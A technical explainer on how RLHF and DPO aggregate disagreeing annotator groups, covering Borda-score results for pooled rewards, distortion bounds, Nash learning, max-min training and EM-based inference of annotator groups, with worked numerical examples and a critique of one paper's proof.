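# Pooled and Group-wise Objectives in Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences

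## How people's comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A developer uses many such choices to estimate what people like, then adjusts the model to produce more of it. The method was central to InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. It assumes that annotators, apart from slips and noise, all want the same thing, which is harmless for many prompts but plainly false for others.

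Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example where the assumption fails. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, while others prefer a secular reply about healing taking time. If both groups compare the same two replies, their choices contradict each other, and more data will not resolve the disagreement because neither group is making a mistake. The developer then has to decide whether to fit one measure of quality to everyone's choices or fit one to each group of annotators and then combine the groups.

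### Collecting the comparisons

Formally, a language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on well-written example answers. This starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt, from the reference policy or from several models, and ask annotators to choose the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or politeness.

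The sampling step limits what anyone can learn about disagreement, whichever of the objectives below they use. If the model never offers a spiritual reply to the grieving user, the comparisons can't show that some annotators wanted one. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included one that leaned towards traditional or religious values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

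### Fitting a reward

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward function $r(x, y)$ gives each response a score, and the Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

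Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins 88% of the time.

Fitting the reward means finding the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose, $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the whole set of comparisons. The developer minimizes the logistic loss

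$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which is large when the reward function ranks a pair the wrong way round with confidence. In practice the reward model is usually a copy of the language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a distribution over words.

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, and this limitation matters a good deal once groups are involved. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data can show that someone likes the spiritual reply better than the secular one, and roughly how much better, but not how satisfied that person is with either.

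### From a reward to a policy

With a reward in hand, the developer changes the policy so that high-reward responses become more likely. Maximizing reward alone works badly. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far from the responses annotators saw can end up exploiting its errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

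$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of departure. (Notation varies here: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

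This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of every response by an exponential of its reward and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

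When $\beta$ is small, the exponential can turn a slight preference among annotators into a nearly uniform answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the spiritual and the secular reply equally often, and the fitted reward is 0.3 higher for the spiritual one, which corresponds to annotators choosing it 57% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy also gives the spiritual reply 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^{3}$, about 20 to 1, and the policy gives it in 95% of conversations.

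Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. The usual workaround is to sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model and adjust the policy to favour the better ones, most often with Proximal Policy Optimization. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut by reading the closed-form solution backwards. Write $s_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for how much more likely, on a logarithmic scale, a policy $\pi$ makes a response than the reference policy does. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

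$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. The developer can then put the policy itself into the logistic loss where the reward used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

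Each training step in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. DPO uses no separate reward model and does not sample during training, but it still contains a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It also makes the same assumption about annotators as the longer procedure with a separate reward model, and pools their choices in the same way.

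### Groups and their weights

An annotator group is any set of annotators whose comparisons a developer treats together. It may consist of people from one country or one age band, or of people whom an algorithm has put together because they choose alike. When groups disagree, the overall probability of a choice is a mixture of theirs:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sum_{g} w_g\, P_g(y_1\succ y_2\mid x), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

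The group weight $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of influence. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use this decomposition to show that a single reward model averages over groups whether or not its developer meant it to. Each group's weight in that average is its share of the comparisons.

A made-up example shows how much the mix of annotators can matter. Suppose the first group's rewards are 2 for the spiritual reply and 0 for the secular one, and the second group's are 0 and 1. The first group then picks the spiritual reply 88% of the time and the second group 27% of the time. If each group supplies half of the comparisons, the spiritual reply wins 57% of them, and a reward fitted to all the comparisons puts it ahead by 0.3. This is the same gap that led to a 95% share of conversations at $\beta = 0.1$. If the first group supplies only a fifth of the comparisons and both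 groups' preferences stay the same, the spiritual reply wins 39%, the reward gap changes sign, and the same training yields a policy that gives the spiritual reply about 1% of the time.

A group's weight in training need not match its share of the data. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained a model on survey opinions from five countries, with 712 items from Japan and 309 from China. Weighting by share of the data gives Japan 28% of the influence and China 12%. Equal weighting gives each country a fifth, and weighting by population would put China far ahead of Japan. All three are defensible for some purpose, and a developer who trains on the file as it stands has chosen the first by default.

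### Three decisions

The methods differ first in whether they learn one reward for everybody or one for each group. The pooled objective fits a single reward to all comparisons, regardless of who made them. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences between individual raters, writes the standard likelihood without the index that identifies the annotator. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable and conflicts between them as noise around a common truth. That assumption suits a question about who is president of South Africa but fits the message about loss poorly. When annotators really disagree, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for RLHF.

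The alternative is to fit a group reward to each group's comparisons alone. This preserves the disagreement between groups, but each reward rests on fewer comparisons. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because pooling blurs real differences between people and splitting makes each estimate noisier.

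An objective is group-wise if it measures reward or loss separately for each group and combines the results by a stated rule. In the example above, a policy that gives the spiritual reply with probability $p$ yields an average reward of $2p$ for the first group and $1-p$ for the second, so raising one group's reward lowers the other's. With equal weights and no penalty, a developer who maximizes average welfare, the mean reward across the population, would always give the spiritual reply. One who cares most about the worst-off group would mix the two replies. That mix depends on the groups' relative reward levels, which the comparisons do not determine. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but makes the first group the worse-off one at every value of $p$. Maximizing the average avoids this problem because the added constant raises every policy's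 score equally.

The remaining decision is whether to train a shared policy or a group-conditioned one. A shared policy answers everyone in the same way. A group-conditioned policy receives the user's group along with the prompt, so the religious user and the secular one could each get the reply they prefer. Conditioning sometimes resolves the conflict between groups, because the closed-form solution applies separately to each pair of prompt and group. A model with unlimited capacity and data could give every group its own best policy, but in a real model the groups still compete for parameters and training steps. Conditioning is also unavailable or unwelcome for some uses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system may not be able to tell which type of user it is serving, and that on matters of truth or safety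 a common standard may be worth more than catering to each person's taste.

Two methods from 2024 show how the decisions combine. Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min training learns a separate reward for each group, then trains one shared policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust preference optimization doesn't learn explicit rewards. It writes the group into the prompt (in their survey experiment, "Opinion of people in" followed by a country's name) and minimizes the DPO loss of whichever group the policy currently fits worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists both as methods that bring worst-group priorities into policy training, though they define "worst" differently. In max-min training it means the lowest reward from an answer that all groups share, while in group-robust preference optimization it means the poorest prediction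 of a group's own choices by a policy that can tell the groups apart.

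## What one pooled reward model optimizes

A pooled reward model never receives an annotator's group, so a group can influence it only by shifting the overall share of people who prefer one response to another. For a single pair, write $P$ for that share and $\Delta = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$ for the fitted difference in reward. The pair contributes

$$-P\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

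to the loss, which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = P$. Since $P$ is the mixture $\sum_g w_g P_g$ of the groups' choice probabilities, the fit aims to match that mixture on every pair, as Chakraborty and colleagues show.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, there may be no reward function that matches the groups' average choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If one response beats a second at 2 to 1, and the second beats a third at 3 to 1, the first must beat the third at 6 to 1. Every group's choices can obey this rule while their average breaks it. Pooled training then has to compromise between pairs, giving the most weight to those that come up most often.

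### The Borda theorem

If the reward model is flexible enough, the compromise has a simple description. Suppose a developer builds each comparison on a prompt by drawing two responses independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, which gives every candidate response a positive probability. The Borda score of a response is then

$$B(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

where a response ties with itself, so $P(y\succ y) = 1/2$. Assume unlimited comparisons, and let the reward of each response vary freely. The theorem is that any finite reward $r^*$ that minimizes the pooled loss ranks responses exactly by Borda score:

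$$r^*(y) > r^*(y') \iff B(y) > B(y')$$

The proof takes a few lines. Changing $r(y)$ affects every comparison that involves $y$, and adding up the effects gives, apart from a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \mu(y)\sum_z \mu(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\Big]$$

The bracket is the predicted win rate of $y$ against $z$ minus the actual one. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and $\mu(y)$ is positive, so

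$$B(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)$$

In other words, the fitted model gets each response's overall win rate right even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now let $f(t) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma(t - r^*(z))$. This function is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is, and the last equation is $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward, which completes the proof.

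A finite minimizer exists whenever every response has some chance of beating every other, which is the case if annotators follow Bradley–Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* covers the remaining cases by adding a small penalty on large rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity behind the result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

In the closed-form solution for the policy, the responses with the highest Borda scores gain most in probability relative to the reference policy, and Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO. If a developer first reduces several people's choices on each pair to a majority vote, which Halpern and colleagues report is common, the fitted reward model instead ranks responses by the Copeland rule. This rule counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins and ignores the size of those majorities.

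### Why this is not average welfare

A response's Borda score averages people's probabilities of choosing it, whereas average welfare averages their rewards. The logistic function converts reward differences into these probabilities, and it flattens out when the differences are large. Someone whose reward for one response is 4 higher than for the other chooses it 98% of the time. Raising the difference to 10 adds less than two percentage points, so a very strong preference affects the Borda score little more than a strong one.

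The objectives can disagree even with only two responses. Suppose that, in the grieving user example, one group assigns a reward of 2 to the spiritual reply and 0 to the secular one, while the other group assigns 0 and 1. The spiritual reply gives higher average welfare once its supporters make up more than a third of annotators, but pooled training ranks it first only once they pass 38%. So at 35%, the pooled reward ranks the secular reply first even though the spiritual one gives higher average welfare.

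That range is narrow, but it widens when feelings are stronger. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of annotators slightly prefer a response (a reward of 1 against 0.5) that the other 10% find offensive (−10 against 0.5). Its average reward is −0.1, below the alternative's 0.5, but it wins 56% of comparisons and ranks first. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which an assistant for college applicants learns from customers who are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but greatly harms the few who need the information.

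Shirali and colleagues' summary-length example is subtler, because there the winner is a response that nobody feels strongly about. Three equally common types of annotator have these rewards:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average welfare. However, types A and C choose medium over short 73% of the time. Type B much prefers short, but this only lowers its own rate of choosing medium to 5%. The three rates average 50.3%, so medium narrowly beats short, and by symmetry it beats long by the same margin. Short and long tie, so medium has the highest Borda score.

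The fitted reward margin is only 0.013, and its effect on the policy depends on the KL penalty. If the reference policy produces all three lengths equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the pooled policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time. The policy that maximizes average welfare under the same penalty writes them less than 2% of the time.

One could defend the medium summary because type C gets nothing from the other two lengths, and a max-min objective would also choose medium. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability and penalizes polarizing responses, and they repeat the old complaint that this favours bland ones. But a developer who pools preferences has not decided in favour of compromise, since in the Pell Grant case the same procedure sacrifices a minority for a small gain to everyone else.

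When the pooled result is this close, annotators can also gain by exaggerating their preferences. Type A annotators choose medium over long about 5% of the time because their choices are slightly noisy. If they always chose long, it would overtake medium in the pooled ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* concludes that, in general, annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

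Shirali and colleagues tested how often a pooled reward model ranks responses in the same order as the true average reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on chatbot comparisons that they had relabelled to simulate three types of user with different preferences about response length. The pooled reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the true average reward did. Training only on labels that all three types shared raised this to 93.9%. Pooling therefore lowered accuracy in this experiment, but the pooled model still ordered most pairs correctly, even though the simulated users were designed to disagree.

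### How sampling changes the ranking

The Borda score contains $\mu$, the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Average welfare does not. Another example from Shirali and colleagues shows how much this can matter, with two equally common types and three responses:

| Type | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

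Response $y_2$ beats $y_1$ in 50.2% of comparisons, but $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57% of the time, while $y_2$ beats $y_3$ only 52% of the time. Type B likes $y_2$ far more than $y_3$, but the logistic function keeps the win probability below 1 however strong that preference is. Type A dislikes $y_2$ enough to choose $y_3$ nearly every time. The pooled model's ranking of $y_1$ and $y_2$ therefore depends on how often $y_3$ is sampled. If the developer samples $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often, $y_1$ ranks above $y_2$ once $y_3$'s share exceeds about 3.7%.

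Sampling makes a difference only because, as described above, no single reward can reproduce all three win rates. Given how $y_1$ and $y_2$ each do against $y_3$, a single Bradley–Terry model would have $y_1$ beat $y_2$ in 55% of comparisons, but $y_1$ actually wins just under half. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more comparisons would not help, because the calculation already assumes an infinite number.

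For language models, paraphrase alone can cause a shift of this size. A model asked the same question many times produces clusters of near-identical answers, and each extra variant raises the weight of its cluster in $\mu$. To correct for this, Halpern and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that near-duplicates share their influence. The method provably keeps rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, but it needs a numerical measure of similarity between texts, and the result depends on which measure the developer picks.

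To see whether real disagreements have this structure, Shirali and colleagues turned to Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The respondents were 45% Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither. After estimating each group's rewards from its answers, Shirali and colleagues compared the two rankings. With uniform sampling, option C has the highest Borda score, although it is only the second or third choice of each group. Average reward favours D, the first choice of Republicans and the second of the unaffiliated. A modest change in sampling, a total variation distance of 0.2 from uniform, replaces C at the top of the Borda ranking. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give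 to any event.)

They chose that question as an illustration, so the count across all the survey questions is better evidence. Of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking for 306, or 20%, and the top option for 136. No reweighting could change the ranking for the rest. In half of the affected questions, a distance below 0.23 was enough to change the ranking. The survey options also stand in for model responses, and stating plans for a next car is different from judging which of two chatbot answers is better.

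### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

No loss function can recover average welfare from the same data. Suppose the spiritual reply wins 55% of comparisons. Everyone might mildly prefer it, with a reward 0.2 higher than for the secular reply. Or 60% of people might prefer it by 2.4, while the other 40% prefer the secular reply by 6. Both populations produce a 55% win rate, but the spiritual reply has the higher average reward in the first, and the secular reply leads by almost 1 in the second.

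The problem arises because a win rate combines how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. The undetermined constants in each group's rewards do not cause it, and they are harmless when rewards are averaged.

Shirali and colleagues prove the impossibility for any continuous model of choice. Their construction starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and then adds indifferent people until they make up 99% of the total. The average reward of every response stays the same, but the comparisons now look almost like coin flips, whatever the original population wanted. An algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can't do better than chance for every such population. To do better, it needs some information about who made which choice.

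### Distortion and Nash learning

If average welfare cannot be maximized, we can still measure how far short a method falls. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this with distortion, a worst-case ratio from voting theory. The paper scales each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that a person with rewards $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,[u(y)-u(y')]\big)$. The parameter $\eta > 0$ sets how reliably choices follow rewards. When it is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick what they like better. (The paper calls this parameter $\beta$, which here already denotes the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average welfare that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average welfare of the method's own policy, for the population where this ratio is largest.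 A method with a distortion of 2 achieves at least half of that maximum in every population.

Their other subject is Nash learning from human feedback, which does without a reward function altogether. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins if a randomly drawn annotator prefers its response, and looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

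Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. Because the game is symmetric, the solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. In practice, developers penalize both players for moving away from the reference policy. The method can also handle cyclic majorities, where most people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$. A reward function can't match all three preferences, while Nash learning can mix the three responses.

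All the bounds involve one quantity:

$$\kappa(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

For large $\eta$ this is close to $\eta/2$.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the reference policy | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | At least $(1-o(1))\,\eta$ and at most $\kappa(\eta)^2$ | At least $e^{\Omega(\eta)}$ |
| Nash learning | $\kappa(\eta)$ | $\kappa(\eta)$ |
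| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $\kappa(\eta)$ | At least $\kappa(\eta)$ |

The term $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $\eta$ grows, and $\Omega(\eta)$ grows at least in proportion to $\eta$. The limit in the last column caps the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the benchmark is the best policy within the same cap.

If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, then $\eta \approx 4.6$ and $\kappa \approx 2.3$. In that case, Nash learning guarantees about 43% of the achievable average welfare, and no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee more. The proven guarantee for pooled training without a cap is about 18%.

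The factor $\kappa$ measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. Let $L = 1/4$ be the curve's slope at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$ its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Write $W$ for average welfare. For any two policies, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big[L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\big]$$

When $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi'$ is the welfare-maximizing policy, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy. So $W(\pi')/W(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \le L/\ell = \kappa(\eta)$. The Borda winner has no such guarantee against the welfare-maximizing response. It only does at least as well as that response against the sampled alternatives, so the argument has to compare the two through those alternatives, which applies the factor twice.

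The exponential lower bound for pooled training needs a more contrived set-up, in which one popular response appears in nearly all comparisons but the reference policy almost never produces it. The pooled reward fits comparisons with the popular response closely but can misorder the two responses that the policy has to choose between. If the developer also draws the two members of each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of pooled training is when developers sample comparisons from the reference policy itself, as many do.

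These are worst cases, and on particular populations Nash learning may do no better than pooling. In the three-response example, it picks $y_2$ no matter how often $y_3$ appears, and $y_2$ beats both rivals and has the highest average reward. In the summary example, it picks medium, which wins 50.3% of the time against each alternative, and without a penalty it would write only medium summaries. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness, since the Nash policy can collapse onto a single response that a majority prefers. Several samples from that policy then give a user no real choice, and the paper proves that extra samples cannot in general raise its guaranteed win rate meaningfully above one half.

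### When the reward model is restricted

The Borda theorem assumes that every response can have its own reward. A real reward model computes all rewards from shared parameters, which lets it generalize to text that nobody has compared. If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted pooled reward ranks the preferred response higher, but a model with shared parameters may not. Halpern and colleagues present a 2024 theorem showing that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank such a pair the wrong way round. Later work extends this result to richer kinds of reward model.

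For example, suppose a reward model scores replies by length alone, and every annotator ranks a detailed 200-word reply first, a crisp 100-word reply second, and a padded 110-word reply third. In two of the three comparisons, the preferred reply is much longer, so the best fit rewards length. The model then scores the padded reply above the crisp one, although every annotator prefers the crisp one. Actual reward models use far richer features, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they fail this way. The theorem does mean that the Borda ranking is an idealization of what pooled training produces.

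### The single-reward impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues also work with linear rewards, and they study how much pooling harms a particular group. They define the diversity of two groups as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between how often the two groups choose a given response. The grieving user's two groups pick the spiritual reply 88% and 27% of the time, so their diversity on that pair is 0.61.

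Write the reward as $r_\phi(x,y) = \langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed vector of features with length at most $D$ and $\phi$ holds the fitted weights. Let $\phi^*$ be the pooled weights and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Lemma 1 states that

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \text{Diversity}(u,j) - \max_{k\neq u}\text{Diversity}(k,j)$$

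for some other group $j$, provided $\epsilon$ is positive, meaning that $u$ lies further from $j$ than any other group does. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply their diversity, and the reasoning is short. The mixture lies a fraction $1-w_u$ of the way from group $u$'s choice probabilities to the other group's, and weights that predict different probabilities must themselves differ. A small and distinctive group therefore ends up furthest from the pooled reward.

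Theorem 1 turns this into a loss for the group. The alignment gap is the group's regret with the KL penalty included: what its own best policy $\pi_u^*$ scores on the group's penalized objective, minus what the pooled policy scores. The stated bound is

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Psi^{\top}\Psi$ built from the responses' features, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast log-probabilities can change as the policy changes. The proof assumes unlimited data, a policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability, and a single reward that reproduces the mixture exactly. The last assumption fails in the three-response example above.

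The appendix does not prove the bound in this form. Its last step starts from a gap of at least $\frac{\lambda}{4\beta^2L_\pi}\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$ and applies Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives $\epsilon^2(1-w_u)^2/16D^2$, but the proof continues with $\epsilon(1-w_u)/16D^2$. Since $\epsilon$ and $1-w_u$ are both at most 1, the printed bound is larger than the proof supports. For a group with a fifth of the data and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the printed bound is about six times too large.

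Earlier steps also lose a factor of $\beta$, use $L_\pi$ where its square belongs, and drop the normalizing term $\log Z(x)$. Dropping that term is the most serious error, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes the distance between reward functions without changing any policy.

The qualitative conclusion survives, and it needs none of this machinery. Substituting the closed-form solution into group $u$'s own objective gives the gap exactly, for any policy $\pi$:

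$$\text{Gap}_u(\pi) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is zero only when $\pi$ is the group's own best policy. In the spiritual and secular example, with equal groups and $\beta = 0.1$, the group that prefers the secular reply loses about 0.93 under the pooled policy, and the other group loses less than 0.1.

The formula holds for every shared policy, regardless of the objective used to train it. If two groups have different best policies, no shared policy can match both, including one trained to maximize the worst-off group's reward (max-min training). The theorem gives no reason to prefer max-min training to pooling, because that choice depends on how one weighs one group's loss against another's.

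Chakraborty and colleagues' measurements are more specific to pooling. They had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators, one that wanted answers an elementary school pupil could follow and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field would understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of both groups' choices and tested how often it predicted each group's. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the training ratio.

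| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority happens between equal groups and a 2:1 split. At 2:1 the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip would, and at 10:1 its accuracy is another seven points lower. Accuracy for the majority rises about six points between equal groups and 2:1, then stops rising. With equal groups, the model predicts each group's choices correctly about two thirds of the time or more. This would be impossible if the groups had made opposite choices on the same pairs, so these simulated groups must have shared some preferences.

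The plain average, which Chakraborty and colleagues report as total accuracy, falls steadily because it counts both groups equally. A developer would more likely test on held-out comparisons with the same mix as the training data. On that measure, the model trained at 10:1 scores 0.689, slightly better than the one trained on equal groups, and the developer would not see the minority's 0.42.

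## Learning a separate reward for each group

If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can learn group rewards with existing methods by sorting the comparisons by group and minimizing the logistic loss on each group's data separately. In the grieving user example, the spiritual reply's reward is then 2 higher than the other reply's for the first group and 1 lower for the second, regardless of how many annotators each group has. The developer can also train a single model $r(x,y,g)$ on all the comparisons, with the group as an extra input, for example as a line of text before the prompt. This model can learn shared preferences, such as a dislike of factual errors, from all the data and use the group label only where the groups differ.

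Preference data often have no group labels. Ge, Halpern and colleagues point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers either. Some datasets record traits such as age or country, but these may not track differences in what people prefer. If the data show which choices came from the same person, the developer can try to infer the groups from those choices.

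### Inferring the groups

The standard method for learning a separate reward for each group is expectation-maximization. The developer picks a number of groups $K$ and starts with $K$ reward models that differ a little. The algorithm computes how well each reward explains each annotator's choices, then refits each reward with more weight on the annotators whose choices it explains better than the other rewards do. It repeats these steps until the rewards change little.

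Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which places each annotator $h$ entirely in one group:

$$u(h) = \arg\max_{k}\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of $h$'s comparisons, and the product is the probability of all of $h$'s choices if $h$'s reward were $r_k$. Each reward model then trains only on comparisons from the annotators assigned to it.

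Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a soft version, in which an annotator can belong partly to several groups. Annotator $i$'s degree of membership in group $k$ is

$$q_{ik} = \frac{w_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l} w_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$-th choice, $P_k$ is its probability under the current reward for group $k$, and $w_k$ is the current estimate of that group's size. The refitting step sets $w_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over all annotators. It then trains each reward on everyone's comparisons, with annotator $i$'s counting $q_{ik}$ times. Chidambaram and colleagues put a DPO policy in place of the reward model, so their procedure ends with one policy per group.

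Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the spiritual reply has an 88% chance of winning under the first group's current reward and a 27% chance under the second's. An annotator who picks a spiritual reply once has a 77% probability of belonging to the first group. Picking it on all three of three similar prompts raises this to 97%. Picking it on two of the three gives only 64%, but hard assignment still puts the annotator in the first group as if that were certain.

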